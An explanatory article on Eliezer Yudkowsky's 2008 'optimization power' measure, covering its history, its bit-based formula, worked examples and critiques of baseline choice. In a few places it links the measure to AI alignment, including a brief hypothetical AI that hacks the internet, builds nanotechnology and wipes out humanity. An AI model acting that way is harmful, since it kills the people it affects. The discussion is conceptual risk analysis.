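# Optimization Power in Bits: The 2008 Measure and the Small-Target View of AI Alignment

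## The 2008 posts and the ideas they assume

Optimization power measures how much a process achieves, judged by that process's own preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed the measure in a 2008 blog post, *Optimization*. Engineers, chess programs and natural selection all produce results that would almost never arise by chance, and Yudkowsky based his measure on that improbability. The less likely a random draw from all possible results is to do as well, the more power the process has exerted. He expressed this power in bits, the unit information theory uses for improbability.

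The measure is based on the picture of a tiny target in a vast space. The same picture shaped how many people think about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans want. On this view, only a small part of the possible futures is acceptable to humans, and an AI will miss that part unless somebody aims it precisely. The measure and the alignment argument share an author and a vocabulary, but that doesn't show that the measure supports the argument.

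### Why "optimization" and not "intelligence"

In 2008 Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote the posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and they moved to the forum LessWrong the following year. Most readers were not AI specialists, but a few were, including Shane Legg, who argued with Yudkowsky in the comments and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky was also writing for Hanson, with whom he debated at length in late 2008 what a self-improving AI would do to the world. Anyone who claims that such a machine would far surpass everyone else needs to explain what it would have more of.

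Yudkowsky expected such readers to ask first what he meant by "intelligence", and he had two reasons to answer with a different word. First, he wrote in *Belief in Intelligence* that the term is too narrow, since natural selection is not a mind but also produces results that an observer can partly foresee without foreseeing the steps. Second, people could argue over the word without addressing the danger, because somebody can always insist that a machine is merely mechanical and so "not really intelligent". Yudkowsky replied in *Optimization* that if this machine put out a sequence of actions that broke into the internet, built molecular nanotechnology (machinery assembled atom by atom) and wiped out humanity, everyone would still be dead, whether or not the machine counted as intelligent.

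From this he concluded that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. It is sufficient because the nanotechnology case doesn't require the AI to be conscious or resemble a person. It is necessary because an AI that can only weakly steer the future toward what it prefers can do little good or harm. The claim holds only if the power extends to outcomes that people care about, so it doesn't apply to a program that can only play chess, however well it plays.

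In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how this notion differs from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that looked unlikely beforehand. This is a problem for the notion as a definition of intelligence. It matters much less for the argument about danger, because a catastrophe would be just as bad if the AI used money to cause it.

Yudkowsky described the change of vocabulary as a personal turning point. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, from September 2008, he wrote that he had learned to look past the word "mind" and see a physical process that, just by obeying the laws of physics, restricts its future to a small region of possible outcomes.

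### The order of the posts

Yudkowsky published the ideas in pieces over about four months. *Optimization and the Singularity* appeared on 23 June 2008. Two days later, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he wrote that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because the label covers a vastly larger range of things than "human" does. He drew all possible minds as one part of a still larger space of optimization processes. *Optimization* followed on 13 September and gave the measure in a single paragraph.

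At the end of October he returned to the subject and wrote a post a day. *Belief in Intelligence* (25 October) examined what it means to believe that a player is strong. *Aiming at the Target* (26 October) explained preference orderings. *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October) restated the measure and added ten remarks on its subtleties. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October) defined intelligence by considering the resources a process uses as well as its optimization power. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (29 October), he answered an objection from Hanson and invited economists to do better.

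That last post also compares the idea with earlier definitions of intelligence. Legg had collected 71 of them, and Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts". He found the 18 from AI researchers more useful. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The inventor Ray Kurzweil stressed the best use of limited resources, including time. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like "an immense search space". Yudkowsky thought such definitions were about as close as one could get to his own without measuring anything in bits.

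Several requirements led him to measure in bits. He wanted a quantity, as an aircraft designer wants a figure for lift and not just a verdict on whether the thing flies. He also wanted a measure that was not specific to humans. That ruled out IQ, just as a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon would have been no use to the Wright brothers. Finally, the measure had to avoid the arbitrary scale of utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. Adding 3 to all of those numbers, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Average utility therefore cannot rank two minds that want different things, but the rarity of equally good outcomes can at least be put on a common scale.

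Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can compute the measure for a real-world problem, but he defended it as an ideal that usable methods might approximate. One reader, Toby, complained that without a worked example the proposal was no more precise than Legg and Hutter's.

### Outcomes, orderings, probabilities and bits

The measure rests on four ideas. The first is the **outcome space**, the set of all results under consideration, which Yudkowsky also called the state space or configuration space. It might be every possible final position of a chess game, or every possible sequence of turns on a drive across town. Such spaces quickly become very large. In *Aiming at the Target*, he wrote that a full-sized Go board has roughly 10<sup>180</sup> legal positions, with more than 300 legal moves on each early turn, nearly all of them foolish for a player who wants to win.

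A **preference ordering** ranks those outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. Yudkowsky's example is A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where B and C are tied above A, and D and E are tied for best. The ordering leaves out how much better D is than C. Chess needs only three classes, because a player prefers wins to draws and draws to losses, and values all wins equally. Yudkowsky suggested imagining all the outcomes as a huge circle, with the best at the centre and equally good ones on the same ring. Optimizing means landing near the centre. The **target region** contains every outcome at least as good as some threshold, which is every outcome on or inside a chosen ring.

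A **probability distribution** over outcomes divides a total of 100% among them according to how strongly someone expects each one. Yudkowsky's example is a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to predict the next move can only guess which move is best, so he makes the same guess for both men. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he assigns a larger share of the probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a passenger whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive, even though she can't predict any of the turns.

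The measure also needs a **baseline distribution**, which describes what to expect if no optimization is taking place. In the simplest case, it treats all outcomes as equally likely.

Bits measure improbability by counting halvings. An event with a chance of one in two has an improbability of one bit, one in four is two bits, and one in eight is three. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach it from 1. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a 20-bit event has a chance of about one in a million. If a driver passes twenty junctions and can turn left or right at each, there are about a million possible routes. If only one leads to the supermarket, getting there by tossing a coin at every junction has an improbability of 20 bits, or 19 bits if two routes lead there. Optimization power is the improbability, in bits, of the set of outcomes at least as good as the one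 achieved. Yudkowsky chose logarithms because raw odds soon become unwieldy. For example, matching a Shakespeare play by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries.

These ideas also roughly define an **optimization process** as anything that reliably moves outcomes up some preference ordering. Yudkowsky's working test in *Optimization* was whether a thing is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state and exact actions. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, passes because it is easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. A billiard table fails because one normally has to follow every collision to know where the balls will stop. A coin that always lands heads also fails, because the rule "it always lands heads" predicts the result without mentioning a goal.

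Readers questioned what should count as optimization. Hanson pointed out that any behaviour can pass for the optimization of something unless one starts with a narrow enough idea of which preferences are plausible. Yudkowsky answered that a belief about preferences must make some outcomes more surprising than others in advance. Under *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader observed that a pinball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine and asked whether gravity was therefore a genius. Another reader replied that the odds at each bumper are enough to predict where the ball will finish, whereas nobody can predict Kasparov's win without knowing that he is trying to win.

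That reply works for an observer who can only guess at the moves. An observer who knew the true odds of every move in every position could also compute the result of the chess game. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and have no use for talk of goals. Whether it is useful to call something an optimizer therefore depends partly on the observer.

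### The Toyota Corolla

Yudkowsky's main illustration, which he used in both *Optimization* and *Aiming at the Target*, is a Toyota Corolla. A Corolla contains very roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a car of any kind. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who picked an arrangement at random every Planck interval (about 5 × 10<sup>-44</sup> seconds) would wait many ages of the universe for a wheeled wagon, let alone an internal combustion engine. About 10<sup>61</sup> Planck intervals, or about 2<sup>202</sup>, have passed since the Big Bang, so if he is right, producing even a crude wagon takes more than 200 bits of optimization.

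The set of vehicles that do run is also enormous, and most of them suit a human driver less well than the Corolla. Of the thousands of ways to rearrange the parts of its air conditioner, for example, nearly all leave a recognizable car whose air conditioner does not work. Non-vehicles and inferior vehicles therefore vastly outnumber arrangements at least as good as the Corolla. The car is not *optimal*, since a few arrangements are faster, safer and more economical. Yudkowsky still called it *optimized* because its designers had to hit a tiny target to get a working car at all.

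He said explicitly that all this assumes the designers wanted a means of travel. If arrangements of the same atoms were ranked by their merit as sculpture, the Corolla would have a different rank and therefore a different number of bits.

Popular audiences often asked whether the example was the same as the creationist argument that a box of shaken atoms would never yield a rabbit. Yudkowsky agreed that shaking would never produce one, but said creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps helpful chance mutations and so accumulates complexity over billions of years. Improbability in his measure always means improbability under random selection, so an "improbable" result may be the expected one when an optimization process is at work.

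### How well a process steers, and where

The preference ordering in the Corolla example does not have to be a good one. The measure takes somebody's preferences as given and scores how high the outcome ranks in them, so an AI that achieved a terrible goal would score just as well as one that achieved an admirable goal. Yudkowsky noted in *Optimization* that powerful optimization processes need not share an ordering, and that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good.

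He has kept the distinction since. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Minds that get better at prediction tend to agree, because they are all predicting the same world, but getting better at steering doesn't make them agree on where to steer. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally able.

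Talk of targets makes it easy to confuse two questions. The first is how to measure what a process has achieved, given an outcome space, an ordering and a baseline. The second uses one ordering, human values, and one threshold, a future that people could accept. It is how much of the space of possible futures lies above that threshold (the **good region**), and whether an AI would be likely to miss it. A small good region would not by itself show that an AI would be likely to miss it. For example, working cars are a vanishingly small share of the arrangements of 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, but Toyota's factories build them every working day.

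## How optimization power is calculated

The calculation takes four steps. First, rank the outcomes by the preferences of the process in question. Next, pick out the outcome that the process achieved and every other outcome that ranks at least as high. Add up the probabilities of all these outcomes under the baseline distribution. Finally, take the base-2 logarithm of the total and reverse its sign, so that a probability of 1/8, or 2<sup>−3</sup>, becomes 3 bits. In symbols:

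OP(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(x′ ⪰ x)

Here OP is optimization power, x is the outcome achieved, P is the baseline distribution, and x′ ⪰ x means that outcome x′ is at least as good as x. If all outcomes are equally likely, P(x′ ⪰ x) is the number of outcomes at least as good as x divided by the total number of outcomes. In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum.

In information theory, an event's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of its probability. Alex Altair (2023) points out in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that optimization power is the surprisal of the event "the state ranks at least as high as x", rather than of x itself. The difference matters because every individual outcome in a large space is improbable. Any particular order of a 52-card pack has a surprisal of about 226 bits, so the surprisal of the exact order can't distinguish a stacked pack from a fairly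 shuffled one.

The ranking must cover every pair of outcomes. Altair notes that otherwise nobody could say whether to credit the process with getting above a given state. The ranking must also contain no cycles. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gave the example of three gene variants, where A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. He would not say that natural selection is optimizing in such a cycle, unless the stages along the way are valuable in themselves. A reader replied that some apparent cycles are harmless. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time, because he values each one less when he has just had it.

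### Eight states and a tidying robot

Suppose a system has eight equally likely states and no two of them tie in preference. The score then depends only on the rank of the state the process reaches.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
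| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

Each additional bit halves the share of states that would have done at least as well. Moving from the second-best state to the best therefore adds a whole bit, while moving from the worst to the second worst adds only a fifth of a bit. Every state is at least as good as the worst, so the worst state always scores zero, and no score is negative.

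Ties lower the score. Altair illustrates this with three coin flips and a preference for as many heads as possible. There are again eight equally likely states, but they fall into four classes by number of heads. Only one state has three heads, so it scores 3 bits. Three states have two heads, and together with the three-heads state they make up four of the eight, so two heads scores only 1 bit.

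Now suppose a robot is tidying a room with only two states, tidy and untidy. Its builder is almost certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and gives a tidy room a baseline probability of 1/2048. If the robot succeeds, no state is better than the outcome, so the total probability is 1/2048, or 2<sup>−11</sup>, and the score is 11 bits. If it fails, the score is zero. A space of two states can give a much higher score than a space of eight because the score depends on the baseline probabilities, not the number of states.

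### Uncertain results and plans

These examples score an outcome that has already happened. For an action whose result is uncertain, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a LessWrong post from 2023, uses the average score over the possible results:

OP(a) = Σ<sub>x</sub> p<sub>a</sub>(x) · OP(x)

In this formula, p<sub>a</sub>(x) is the probability that action a leads to outcome x. If the robot tidies the room three times in four, its average is ¾ × 11 + ¼ × 0, or 8.25 bits. The average doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, a limitation that several later proposals were meant to correct.

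A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* arrived at the same kind of average by considering a machine that solves a puzzle like a small Rubik's cube. The puzzle has eight equally likely positions: one is best, one is second best, and the other six tie for last. If the machine reaches the second-best position twice and the best once, it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33 bits a run, but three runs are a small sample. If in the long run it reaches the best position nine times in ten and the second best otherwise, its expected score is 2.9 bits. The commenter suggested using "optimization pressure" for what a process exerts on one occasion and keeping "optimization power" for the expected value.

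Yudkowsky dealt with uncertain results differently. He proposed ranking plans instead of outcomes, by their expected utility, which is the average utility of a plan's possible results weighted by their probabilities. The score then depends on how few of the possible plans are at least as good:

OP(plan) = −log<sub>2</sub> M(plans with equal or greater expected utility)

M is a baseline distribution over plans. If only 4 of 1,024 equally likely plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's, the chosen plan scores 8 bits, however it turns out. A gambler who spends his savings on lottery tickets and wins has reached a rare outcome, but his plan scores close to zero because nearly any other use of the money had a higher expected utility.

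This variant needs more information than the original because it requires a numerical utility for each outcome, not just a preference ordering. Someone must also supply the probabilities of each plan's results. Yudkowsky warned in *Optimization* that an observer who uses his own probabilities will underestimate a mind that knows more than he does, because its plans will look worse to him than they are. The main sign of this, he wrote, is that the mind keeps achieving more on average than the observer expected of its plans. Yudkowsky also thought a similar calculation could score a device like the Toyota Corolla, which people value mainly for what they can do with it.

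### Adding bits

Scores for independent targets add. Suppose a process hits two targets, one with a baseline probability of 1/4 and the other 1/8. If the two are independent under the baseline, the baseline probability of hitting both is 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32. The separate scores are 2 bits and 3 bits, and the joint score is 5 bits, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

The sum is correct only if the joint target is "at least this good in the first task and at least this good in the second". A process that can trade one task off against the other has a larger target. Suppose two independent systems each have eight equally likely states, worth 0 to 7 points, and outcomes are ranked by total points. A process gets 6 points from the first system and 7 from the second. Scored separately, those results are worth 2 and 3 bits, which add up to 5. But three of the 64 possible pairs,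 (6, 7), (7, 6) and (7, 7), total at least 13 points, so the joint score is log<sub>2</sub>(64/3), or about 4.4 bits.

Because bits add, a process also scores more by repeating itself. The commenter with the puzzle machines found it odd that a machine that reaches the best position twice should get 6 bits instead of 3, as if the second run had made it stronger. The total makes sense as a measure of work done, but comparing the abilities of two machines would require dividing each total by the number of runs.

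### The score of a random draw

A process that does no optimizing still scores above zero on average. A random draw from the eight states in the table averages 1.09 bits. In a continuous space without ties, the average is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

The reason is that half of all random draws land in the better half of the space and score at least 1 bit. A quarter score at least 2 bits, an eighth at least 3, and in general the chance of scoring at least s bits is 2<sup>−s</sup>. The average is the area under that curve:

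∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> 2<sup>−s</sup> ds = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44

The scale has no negative values, so bad draws can't cancel out good ones, and the error becomes large when summed over many cases. Someone who added up the scores of a hundred independent random draws would report about 144 bits of optimization where none had taken place.

Now suppose a process makes N random draws and keeps the best. This is a very simple kind of optimization, and its average score has an exact formula. The scores of random draws follow the same distribution as the lifetimes of radioactive atoms with a half-life of one unit, since half of them exceed 1, a quarter exceed 2, and so on. The best of N draws corresponds to the last of N atoms to decay. With N atoms left, the average wait for the next decay is 1/N of the average wait for a single atom, then 1/(N − 1) of it, and so on down to the last atom. Adding up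 the waits gives:

average score of the best of N = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln 2 = H<sub>N</sub> / ln 2

The sum in brackets, H<sub>N</sub>, is the Nth harmonic number. For N = 1, the formula gives the 1.44 bits of a single draw. It gives 4.2 bits for N = 10 and about 10.8 bits for N = 1,000, nearly as much as the tidying robot. For large N, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit.

Altair raised the problem with the zero point in a footnote, noting that a randomly chosen state has an even chance of scoring more than 1 bit. He felt that an average state should score zero and the worst state less than zero. He compared this to voltage, which has meaning only as a difference between two points. He therefore subtracts the score of a system's starting state from the score of the state it reached, and calls the result *relative optimization*. A system that moves from the fourth-best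 of eight states to the best gets 3 − 1 = 2 bits. One that stays in the same state gets zero, and one that moves to a worse state gets a negative number.

### A switch and a photon

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also described the score as a kind of *negentropy*, or negative entropy. Entropy is the number of bits of information an observer lacks about a system's exact state. Someone who knows only that a system is in one of eight equally likely states lacks 3 bits. If they learn that it is in one of the best two, they lack only 1 bit. The difference of 2 bits is the optimization power of reaching the second-best state.

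Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Yudkowsky uses the example of a switch to show how optimization is still possible. The switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0. Somebody then forces it to 1, which saves the world. The switch has lost one bit of entropy, so at least one bit must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Total physical entropy hasn't decreased, but people care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so relative to their preferences the entropy of the universe has gone down by one bit.

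The example works because humans care about a few things in the world and not about most others. Yudkowsky argued that without this division, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization, because there would be nowhere harmless to put the entropy. A reader asked whether another mind might notice only the photon in the same event and conclude that a "photon maximiser" had hit the switch by accident, a description the formula allows.

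The tidying robot can't have removed 11 bits of uncertainty, because the builder was almost sure that the room would be untidy and his baseline contains only about 0.006 bits of entropy. The 11 bits measure how far the actual result departs from the one he expected without a robot. The general form of the negentropy reading therefore uses *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It compares the baseline with the same baseline restricted to the target region, and the result always equals optimization power.

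### A high score as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky also interpreted the number as the surprise an observer who believed no optimization process was present would feel at the outcome. He concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence for processes that produce them.

Statisticians use nearly the same quantity, the *S-value*, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of a p-value. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis, and all the assumptions behind the test, are true. Optimization power is an S-value in which the hypothesis is "no optimizer" and "at least as good" replaces "at least as extreme". Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting p-values to S-values and comparing them with runs of heads from a fair coin. The usual threshold for a "significant"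 finding, p = 0.05, comes to 4.3 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* (Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan, 2022) puts the standard physicists required for the discovery of the Higgs boson at 21.7 bits.

The measure therefore shares the weaknesses of p-values. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky had used a tail area, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed. Deciding between two hypotheses requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual result is under each. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, and the observed result scores 10. An unoptimized process would do that well only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would never do so badly, so the result is evidence against an optimizer.

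The commenter allowed that the reading might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. If the upper limit is 100 bits, an optimizer has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits, while an unoptimized draw has a 1 in 2,048 chance. A score in that range therefore favours the optimizer by about 20 to 1, much less than the 1,024 to 1 one might infer from the tail area. A score between 20 and 21 bits favours it by about 21,000 to 1, while a score below 1 bit counts against it by 50 to 1. Yudkowsky was right that very high scores are strong evidence under this assumption, but the strength of the evidence depends on what optimizers tend to achieve as well as on the score.

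How the observer found the result also matters. Someone who looks through a thousand unrelated events and reports the one with the highest score will report about 10.8 bits on average, even if no optimizer was involved in any of them. Rafi and Greenland add that an S-value is evidence only against the whole set of assumptions behind a test, and doesn't support any particular alternative. Likewise, a high optimization score may only mean that the baseline was wrong.

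One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a related difficulty, complaining that a person who understood an agent's inner workings would find its success unsurprising and would have to call it less optimized. Another replied that the measure uses how surprised the observer would be *if* he believed that no optimizer was present, rather than what he actually believes, so learning how the agent works doesn't change it. The first reader objected that one wouldn't explain what an atom is by describing how surprising the world would be without atoms. The second then separated the definition of optimization, which is that a system's state moves up an ordering, from the measure of how much of it occurs, just as an object's length is not what makes it an object. These replies answer the original complaint, but the score still depends on somebody's beliefs about a world without the optimizer.

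### Preferences that fit any behaviour

All these readings take the preference ordering as given. If an observer may choose the ordering after seeing the result, he can rank the state that occurred above all the others and give it the highest possible score, which is 3 bits for any of the eight states in the table. This calculation underlies Hanson's objection that any behaviour optimizes some preferences. The difficulty is still under discussion. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, lists "trivial optimization targets" among the hard cases for a formal definition. It says that a good definition has to explain why they don't count, though it doesn't treat them as a serious threat.

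Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson relied on the *Minimum Message Length* principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. A claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must therefore shorten the description of what happens by at least the claim's own length.

His example is a coin flipped 30 times with a random-looking result. Perhaps a mind wanted exactly that sequence, but specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips, so the hypothesis saves nothing. For the tidying robot, by contrast, an efficient code based on the builder's baseline needs 11 bits to report a tidy room, and so 110 bits for ten tidy days in a row. If it takes 40 bits to say that the room contains a machine that almost always leaves it tidy, the ten days then need almost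 no further description, and the message is about 70 bits shorter. An observer who invented a new preference every day to match the state of the room would have to describe each one and would save nothing.

Yudkowsky described this as a kind of bookkeeping. Some of the evidence is needed to support the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power. Whatever the hypothesis explains beyond that is a net gain. He told Hanson that, in practice, most things worth calling optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than the interval between observations, and that similar things often have similar preferences, as humans do. An observer can therefore learn the preferences from some cases and test them on others.

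Yudkowsky can sometimes recognize optimization without knowing the final goal. He imagined finding alien machinery in space with flexible cables that carry large currents and superconduct at high temperatures. Because such cables move electricity extraordinarily well, they would point to an optimizer even if nobody could tell what the electricity was for.

The reply is weakest when there is only one result to explain. Yudkowsky conceded in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* that, for a single problem, stating the goal may not make the message much shorter than just stating the output.

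## How the baseline distribution changes the result

Two people can agree on what a process achieved and what it prefers, and still give it very different scores, because the score also depends on the baseline distribution. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an example in 2012. An agent has to print a whole number, zero or above, and it prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer allows ten digits and all outputs are equally likely under the baseline, 0 is the best of 10<sup>10</sup> possible outputs and scores log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>10</sup>), or 33.2 bits. If the printer allows twenty digits, the same 0 scores 66.4 bits because there are many more worse outputs, even though the task is no harder.

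Armstrong took the point from Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on LessWrong. Tyler's example was finding the smallest prime number above a million. The answer is 1,000,003 whether the search goes up to a billion or a trillion, but the score rises from about 30 bits to about 40. Tyler had already objected in 2008, in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, that the score seemed to depend more on the size of the space than on anything else. Many search spaces have no natural limit. Someone looking for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome might consider programs of up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10. The larger limit probably makes the problem no harder, but it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same program.

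The difficulty is smaller when the score only serves to compare two results on the same task. Suppose there are N equally likely outcomes, of which n<sub>x</sub> are at least as good as x and n<sub>y</sub> are at least as good as y. Then:

OP(x) − OP(y) = log<sub>2</sub>(N/n<sub>x</sub>) − log<sub>2</sub>(N/n<sub>y</sub>) = log<sub>2</sub>(n<sub>y</sub>/n<sub>x</sub>)

An agent that prints 0 scores exactly 3 bits more than one that prints 7, however many digits the printer allows, because N cancels out of the difference. This holds only if the extra outcomes are worse than both results. If the printer also allowed the numbers from −1 to −8, nine outputs would be at least as good as 0 and sixteen at least as good as 7, so the gap would shrink to 0.83 bits.

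If there is no limit on digits, uniform counting fails because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. The baseline must then make some numbers more likely than others. If it assigns probability 1/2 to 0, 1/4 to 1, 1/8 to 2 and so on, printing 0 scores one bit.

### Side or area

Even when everyone agrees on the limits of the space, "equally likely" can mean different things. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre, its owner wants them as small as possible, and it cuts one with a side of 0.1 metres. If every side length is equally likely, a tenth of the baseline probability lies at or below 0.1 metres, and the square scores 3.3 bits. If instead every *area* between 0 and 1 square metre is equally likely, only a hundredth of the probability lies at or below the square's area of 0.01 square metres, and the square scores 6.6 bits.

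Neither choice is more neutral than the other. If the baseline is uniform in the kth power of the side, the score is k × 3.32 bits, so any positive score is possible with a suitable k. The baseline also changes the gap between scores. A square with a side of 0.1 scores one bit more than one with a side of 0.2 if side length is uniform, and two bits more if area is uniform. Only the order of results stays the same, in that a better result never scores less than a worse one under the same baseline.

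Information theory has the same problem with continuous quantities. The entropy of a length changes with the scale used to describe it. Relative entropy doesn't, but it requires a reference distribution, which plays the same role as the baseline.

The problem also arises in a finite space, because somebody has to decide what counts as one outcome. The tidying robot's room had two states, tidy and untidy, and if they were equally likely, a tidy room would score 1 bit. The room could also be described as ten objects, each in one of ten places, with only one tidy arrangement. There are then 10<sup>10</sup> arrangements, and if these are equally likely, the tidy room scores 33.2 bits.

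### What each baseline measures

Yudkowsky's wording allows more than one baseline. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he described a random selection from the space, or from a measure on the space, but also a prior that "describes the unoptimized probabilities". The LessWrong wiki also had both readings. One summary, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), used the chance that the goals would be fulfilled without the process. Another entry called a solution one in a million if matching it would take a million random tries. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong post from the same year, objected that nobody had explained what a random try was.

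The differences are easiest to see when the robot's achievement stays fixed. Suppose its builder still gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. Suppose also that only one of the robot's sixteen cleaning programs suits this room, and that the shortest description of the tidy arrangement takes 15 bits.

| Baseline | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement equally likely | How small a share of the possible arrangements is at least this good | 33.2 bits |
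| What would happen without the robot | How much less likely a result this good would have been in its absence | 11 bits |
| A random choice among the robot's programs | How much its choice mattered, given what it was able to do | 4 bits |
| Simpler arrangements more likely | How unlikely a result this good is when each extra bit of description halves an outcome's probability | About 15 bits |

Counting is the easiest of these to compute, but it can credit a process with optimization it didn't do. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined outcomes in which the laws of physics either hold or break in one of a vast number of ways, with "they hold" ranked best. If there are 1,023 ways of breaking them, a process that does nothing scores 10 bits. The commenter concluded that the measure needs a "counterfactual prior", probabilities for what would have happened with no optimizer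 or with something else in its place. He argued that anyone who tries to do without one will end up with the equivalent of some particular prior and call it objective.

The baseline without an agent handles that case correctly, since the laws of physics would have held anyway. It also gives high scores to actions with large effects. Another reader of the same post imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The best possible world would be extremely unlikely if nobody pressed its button, so whoever presses it might score hundreds of bits. The reader found this odd because both buttons are equally easy to press. If the baseline is a random press, the better button scores 1 bit and the taco scores zero. That seems fairer to the person pressing, but the score no longer reflects that one of the buttons changes the whole world. The random-press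 baseline also requires a list of possible actions, and splitting one action into several changes the score.

A simplicity-weighted baseline can cover an infinite space, such as all possible programs, because its probabilities shrink fast enough to have a finite total. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed it for this generality. The baseline depends on the language used to write the descriptions, as does the amount of information needed to specify a target.

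Yudkowsky noticed that people often use another baseline without realizing it. They treat solutions that are obvious to humans as likely, although a chimpanzee might never find them, and give credit only for doing better. If three people in four would have tidied the room, the robot scores 0.4 bits against a human baseline. Yudkowsky thought people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing programs with what a person would do without apparent effort, rather than with random noise.

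### Imagining the world without the agent

The baseline without an agent fits Yudkowsky's talk of unoptimized probabilities best, but it is hard to define. Armstrong pointed out that the outcomes are final states of the world, and that a complete final state includes the agent. If we say that eight states would have been equally likely without the agent, we mean eight worlds that don't contain it. The world the agent brings about does contain it, so we have to match that world with one of the eight to find its baseline probability.

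It is unclear what most of the eight worlds would be like with the agent added, because an agent can have enormous effects and would never have allowed those worlds. We therefore can't simply say that the matching worlds are the same apart from the agent. Taken literally, a baseline that excludes the robot gives zero probability to every world containing a robot. The score then counts only the probability of robot-free worlds that are at least as good as the actual one, so calculating it requires a ranking of worlds with the robot against worlds without it.

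Armstrong suggested *coarse-graining*, which means grouping worlds by a few features and ignoring the rest. This is simple for the robot, because we can group worlds by the objects on the floor and ignore whether there is a robot in the corner. It is much harder if the agent cares about itself. A company that wants above all to stay in business can't achieve that in any world where it doesn't exist, so its survival would score infinitely many bits. Leaving the company out of the description avoids the infinity, but then the description no longer includes whether the company survived, which was its main goal.

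One also has to decide what takes the agent's place in the baseline. The robot scores 11 bits if its owner would have left the mess, but only 0.15 bits if he would have had a nine in ten chance of tidying the room himself. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to describe either what happens if nobody acts or what happens under some default action. The two differ, for example, when a guard's default action is to lock the door, because the door stays open if nobody acts.

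Some processes avoid most of these questions. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A *selection* process, such as a typical search algorithm, builds and evaluates several candidate solutions, then outputs one. The space of candidates and the standard for judging them are explicit, so anyone can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path. Its target is small relative to other paths it might have taken, which an observer has to specify. The missile may not contain an explicit statement of its goal, so the observer may have to infer that too.

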